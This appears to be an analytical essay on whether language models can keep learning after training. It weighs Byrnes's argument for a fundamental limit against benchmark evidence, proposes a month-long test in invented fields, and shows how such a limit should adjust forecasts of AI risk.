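The most direct way for a model to learn during use is to change its weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. The publication Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. Google has also tried Titans, which has a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, and Nested Learning, which updates different layers at different speeds. Google showed that a model built with Nested Learning, with at most 1.3 billion weights,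 forgot less than standard transformers, but did not test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "not a breakthrough".

When a model changes its weights, its earlier safety tests also no longer apply. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this loss of certification the main drawback of continual learning, ahead of computing time, because every review and test of a released model refers to one set of weights. An inability argument would have the same problem, because it covers only the model the developer tested.

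Another option is a long context, where the weights stay fixed and the model rereads its earlier experience each time. But a model writing 100 tokens a second for eight hours a day would fill a window of two million tokens in under six hours, and would write 57.6 million tokens in a month of 20 working days.

An agent can also keep notes in a file and look things up later. It then has to judge which notes matter. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

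Finally, the developer can retrain the model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says that developers do this every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation. So the model a customer uses on Friday has learned nothing from Monday's conversations, except through its context or notes.

### The case for a fundamental limit

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the most careful case in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Byrnes starts with a program that teaches itself an Atari game by changing its weights over a million rounds. Suppose a transformer trains on a record of the program's moves until it can predict them, and its weights then stay fixed. It may play as well as the program did at any stage in the record. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of a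 million weight changes without changing its own weights. One commenter adds that a transformer with D layers can do at most about D steps of this kind of learning in a single pass.

Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment, which nobody has carried out, in which a model is trained on data with everything related to linear algebra removed and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and because the model's weights would not have changed, it would have to work through that whole chain in every forward pass. Any notes it wrote would be just as hard for it to understand as the textbooks. A person would also find the books unintelligible at first, but after a few weeks her brain would have changed.

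The argument is narrower than the claim that AI cannot keep learning. Byrnes says it doesn't rule out language models leading to superintelligence, and expects that somebody will eventually invent an AI system that does learn continually.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, goes further. It compares people with AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of simulated play. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for only 23 years, so AlphaStar learned more than 2,500 times more slowly. The essay predicts that a human player would lose a short match against such a program but win a series of 100 games over a month by finding its weaknesses. It concludes that AI of this kind cannot do research, because research changes all the time.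 Some of the essay's other evidence is out of date. For example, it says that no language model has ever had a correct new idea in any academic field, but the mathematical results of 2026 are counterexamples.

### The reply

Several commenters told Byrnes that a model does not have to learn everything in a single pass. It can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits it, and start the next pass from that explanation. The earlier results on chain of thought support this in principle, since they also cover a learning algorithm that runs for millions of steps.

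Byrnes accepts this but finds it unrealistic, because a model could follow such a program step by step without understanding what it was computing. So the two sides mostly disagree about a learning limit, namely whether training can produce a model that writes explanations its later passes will understand. The commenter who argued this point most strongly conceded that current models are bad at it and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

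There is now some evidence that systems with fixed weights do learn from experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of tasks that shared a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. They measured each system's gain, which separates what it learned during the test from what it could already do. On Snorkel AI's public *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which covers 301 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 0.241 and GPT-5.4 a gain of 0.189 when they kept earlier tasks in their context. Their average scores were low, at 0.196 and 0.189 respectively. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often drew too much from their latest observation, and that dedicated memory systems did worse than plain context.

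*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that store lessons from feedback. In one run of 23 tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without stored lessons and in 22 with them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved only from 13 to 19, which could be partly luck. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games is stronger evidence that AI can keep learning, because the model had to work out how to play each game.

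These results refute the claim that a model with fixed weights can learn nothing after training, but Byrnes doesn't make it. Byrnes argues that a person who had spent a century reading two billion lines of code, day and night, could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. By that standard, the ARC games may also require only new combinations of familiar ideas. This answer is reasonable, but it could explain away almost any success unless Byrnes says in advance which tasks require new concepts.

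Others expect weight changes to solve the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). He has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so he has a stake in being right.

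In February 2026, Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for a language model, without a separate round of training. *In-Cell Learning* divides the claim that a released model can keep learning into eight steps. It offers a proof of one and measurements for six, while the eighth is still open. This laboratory progress had not reached the leading products by May, when *TFGN* described all of them as frozen at their last round of training.

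### Three versions of the claim

To turn the slogan into a complete claim, we have to fill in the parts listed earlier. The task is a month of work in an unfamiliar field, picked at random from a large stock of invented fields whose concepts build on one another, as in linear algebra. A system succeeds if it learns at least half as much as a typical new employee. It may use computing that costs up to ten times the employee's pay, and it can ask a supervisor the same questions the employee can. The claim is that a system will succeed in at most 10% of these fields. The necessity premise is that a system must succeed in more than 10% of them to have the dangerous capability.

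All three versions share those parts and differ in the rest:

| Part | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System class | A language model with fixed weights and only a context window of up to two million tokens | Any agent built on language models with fixed weights, including its notes and tools | Any AI system, including one that changes its weights or that a company retrains during the month |
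| Period covered | Until the end of 2030 | Until the end of 2035 | No end date |
| Reason for the limit | A month of experience does not fit in the window | Notes are only more text, and fixed weights cannot turn text into new concepts | New learning overwrites old learning, and preventing this costs too much |
| Unproved assumptions | The part that fits is not enough to learn the field | Training cannot produce a model that writes explanations its later passes understand | Nobody will find an affordable way to prevent forgetting |

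The weak version is the easiest to defend, because it takes away nearly everything that would help. The medium version is close to what Byrnes believes. The strong version has the least support. People learn for decades without losing most of what they know, so forgetting on this scale isn't inevitable, and Byrnes and Sutton both expect engineers to overcome it.

### A month in an unfamiliar field

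One test can cover all three versions. An independent team invents 40 fields, such as a new branch of mathematics or the equipment of a fictional factory, and keeps all material about them off the internet. Three new employees spend a month on each field. That takes 120 months of work, which would cost $960,000 at $8,000 a month.

At the end of the month, the system and a fresh copy of it attempt the same new problems. The difference between their scores measures what the system learned. The testers also compare the employees with people who have just started. Without the fresh copy, a system that was good at the field from the first day would look like a fast learner. The testers should also use a separate set of problems to identify and drop any field in which fresh copies already do well.

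*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests give a model a history and ask questions about it, which tests only memory. To test learning, the month has to include feedback that could improve later work. The testers should also change a few rules halfway through, because a good learner drops lessons that are no longer true. An agent that saves its own guesses may later treat them as facts.

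Each field needs a simpler control version with just as many new facts but no chain of concepts. If Byrnes is right, agents will do well on the control versions and badly on the real fields. If they do badly on both, the cause may be poor note-taking.

A system that succeeds in at least 12 of the 40 fields refutes the claim. If its true success rate were 10%, it would do that well less than once in 2,000 tests. The kind of system determines which versions fall:

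- A bare model that passes refutes all three versions, since it also belongs to the larger classes.
- An agent with fixed weights and notes refutes the medium and strong versions.
- A system that changes its weights, or that its developer retrains during the month, refutes only the strong version.

Byrnes has suggested a much cheaper experiment, in an exchange about agents that train on records of other agents learning. Researchers would cut off the record well before the teacher reached its best performance, then see whether the student kept improving beyond anything in the record. If it did, it would have learned how to learn. If it stopped where the record stopped, it had probably only copied what the teacher had learned by then.

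### What each version would exclude

Suppose a version of the claim has survived the test. The table gives a judgement of whether that version would rule out each danger, using the same company thresholds as before.

| Version | Serious cyberattack | Help with biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No, because attackers can add notes and tools | No, because the user can do the learning | No, because companies can add notes and tools |
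| Medium | No, because Astra has already reached the threshold | No, for the same reason | No, because companies can retrain their models |
| Strong | No, because Astra has already reached the threshold | Probably not | It would probably prevent full replacement of staff, but not a doubling of speed |

The medium and strong versions apply to Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cyberattack. Either Astra can learn unfamiliar fields, and these versions are false, or a system can reach the Critical threshold without that ability. In either case, the claim doesn't rule out the danger. An attack does require learning about an unfamiliar network, but this is mostly learning facts, such as which machines are connected, and an agent can write those down.

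Most of the knowledge needed to reach Anthropic's lower biological threshold is in the training data, and the user can spend the month learning. The higher threshold, for new kinds of weapons, depends more on new science, so the strong version of the claim would be somewhat reassuring there. But a model could still supply a leading specialist's existing knowledge to a team that does its own learning.

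The claim matters most for automated AI research. A research staff that could not learn anything new would soon fall behind, and Epoch's finding that current models tend to reuse existing ideas is consistent with that worry. One commenter replied to Byrnes that AI research may need little new learning, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to find. Another suggested treating a series of models as a single learner that improves with each release. A company that automates its research would be training new models anyway, so it might get the learning it needs a few weeks late. Only the strong version of the claim rules out learning through new releases, and even then faster testing of existing ideas could double the speed of progress.

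### What the claim does to a forecast

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. To work out how much a limitation claim should lower a forecast, a forecaster needs three of them:

- q, that the limit is real, here 0.5
- n, that the danger needs the missing ability if the limit is real, here 0.6
- s, that nothing can replace the ability if the limit is real and the danger needs it, here 0.5

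These numbers are invented. The claim blocks the danger only if all three statements are true, which has probability

q × n × s = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

A forecast of F that assumes nothing blocks the danger becomes F × (1 − qns) once the possible limit is taken into account. A forecast of 30% falls to 30% × 0.85 = 25.5%. This is a drop of less than a sixth, rather than a half, even for somebody who thinks the limit is as likely as not to be real.

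The 30% must be a forecast made without considering this limit. Someone who had already lowered it because models cannot keep learning would count the same reason twice.

| Credences | Probability that the claim blocks the danger | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.15 | 25.5% |
| The danger certainly needs the ability (n = 1) | 0.25 | 22.5% |
| The limit is certainly real (q = 1) | 0.30 | 21% |
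| Nothing can replace the ability (s = 1) | 0.30 | 21% |
| The limit is certainly real and s = 0.9 | 0.54 | 13.8% |
| All three credences are 0.9 | 0.73 | 8.1% |

In a product, raising the smallest number by a given amount makes the most difference. Since q and s are equally small, an extra 0.1 on either lowers the forecast by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for n. Even a proof that the limit is real would lower the forecast only to 21%. To halve the forecast, a sceptic would need credences of about 0.8 in all three statements. Strengthening the weakest part of the case is therefore usually better than adding evidence for the part that is already strong.

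The three versions of the claim show a trade-off. The credences below are also invented, and apply to a 30% forecast that AI will replace a company's research staff.

| Version | q | n | s | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 29.8% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 28.2% |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 28.6% |

A weak claim is likely to be true but leaves many substitutes, and strengthening it until few remain makes it much less likely to be true. Switching versions mid-argument hides this trade-off, because it lets a sceptic combine the weak version's 0.95 with the strong version's 0.8. That would give a forecast of 16.3%, which none of the three versions supports.

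### Where the credences come from

Most people who need these numbers would ask experts. In 2019 and early 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 of them, from machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields, about the limits of deep learning. They named 40 limitations between them. Cremer, who published the results in 2021, traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

- Do networks form abstract concepts?
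- How well do they generalise?
- Can they build causal models that explain the world, and do they need to?
- Will planning emerge if their surroundings are complex enough?
- Do they need to learn by intervening in the world?

Cremer counted a question as a source of disagreement when optimists and pessimists used it to support opposite conclusions. For example, optimists saw good results on unseen data as promising, while pessimists thought the same systems needed far too much data to learn each new skill.

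The interviews are useful for listing possible limits, but they can't give a value for q. Cremer chose a varied group of experts rather than a representative one, so the share who believed in a limit means little. Cremer also says the study cannot show how many of the 40 limitations are real or how fundamental they are. The interviews took place before GPT-3, so the experts were talking about much weaker systems.

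One optimist in the study said that anyone who gave human-level AI a 0.1% chance within ten years was not allowing for the possibility that their own model of the world was wrong. The essay about AlphaStar gives artificial general intelligence less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032. For a limit to justify that confidence, q, n and s would all have to be extremely close to 1, unless the forecast was already tiny for other reasons. Lowering a 30% forecast to below 0.1% would require their product to be above 0.996.

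Asking more experts does not solve the problem. Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 review for RAND, point out that nobody has a track record on this question, because general intelligence has not arrived and forecasts of it cannot yet be checked. They cite a study of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. There is also no evidence on whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to practised forecasters, who know how to forecast.

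Expert opinion also changes quickly and depends on the wording of the question. In one series of surveys, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year. In the same survey, the median answer to a question about the full automation of labour was 2116.

Experts disagreed widely on one question about AI that events may since have settled. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. The more confident group did better, if a proof by a person and an AI working together counts. But a single question is far too little evidence to show whose credence about continual learning to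 trust.

With evidence this poor, a range is more honest than a single number. If q could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 while n and s stay at 0.6 and 0.5, the forecast lies between 21.9% and 29.1%. If all three values could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, it lies between 8.1% and almost 30%. The month-long test would narrow the range for q. Narrowing the ranges for n and s would require studying what research staff learn in a typical month and how much of it a company could supply by retraining its models.
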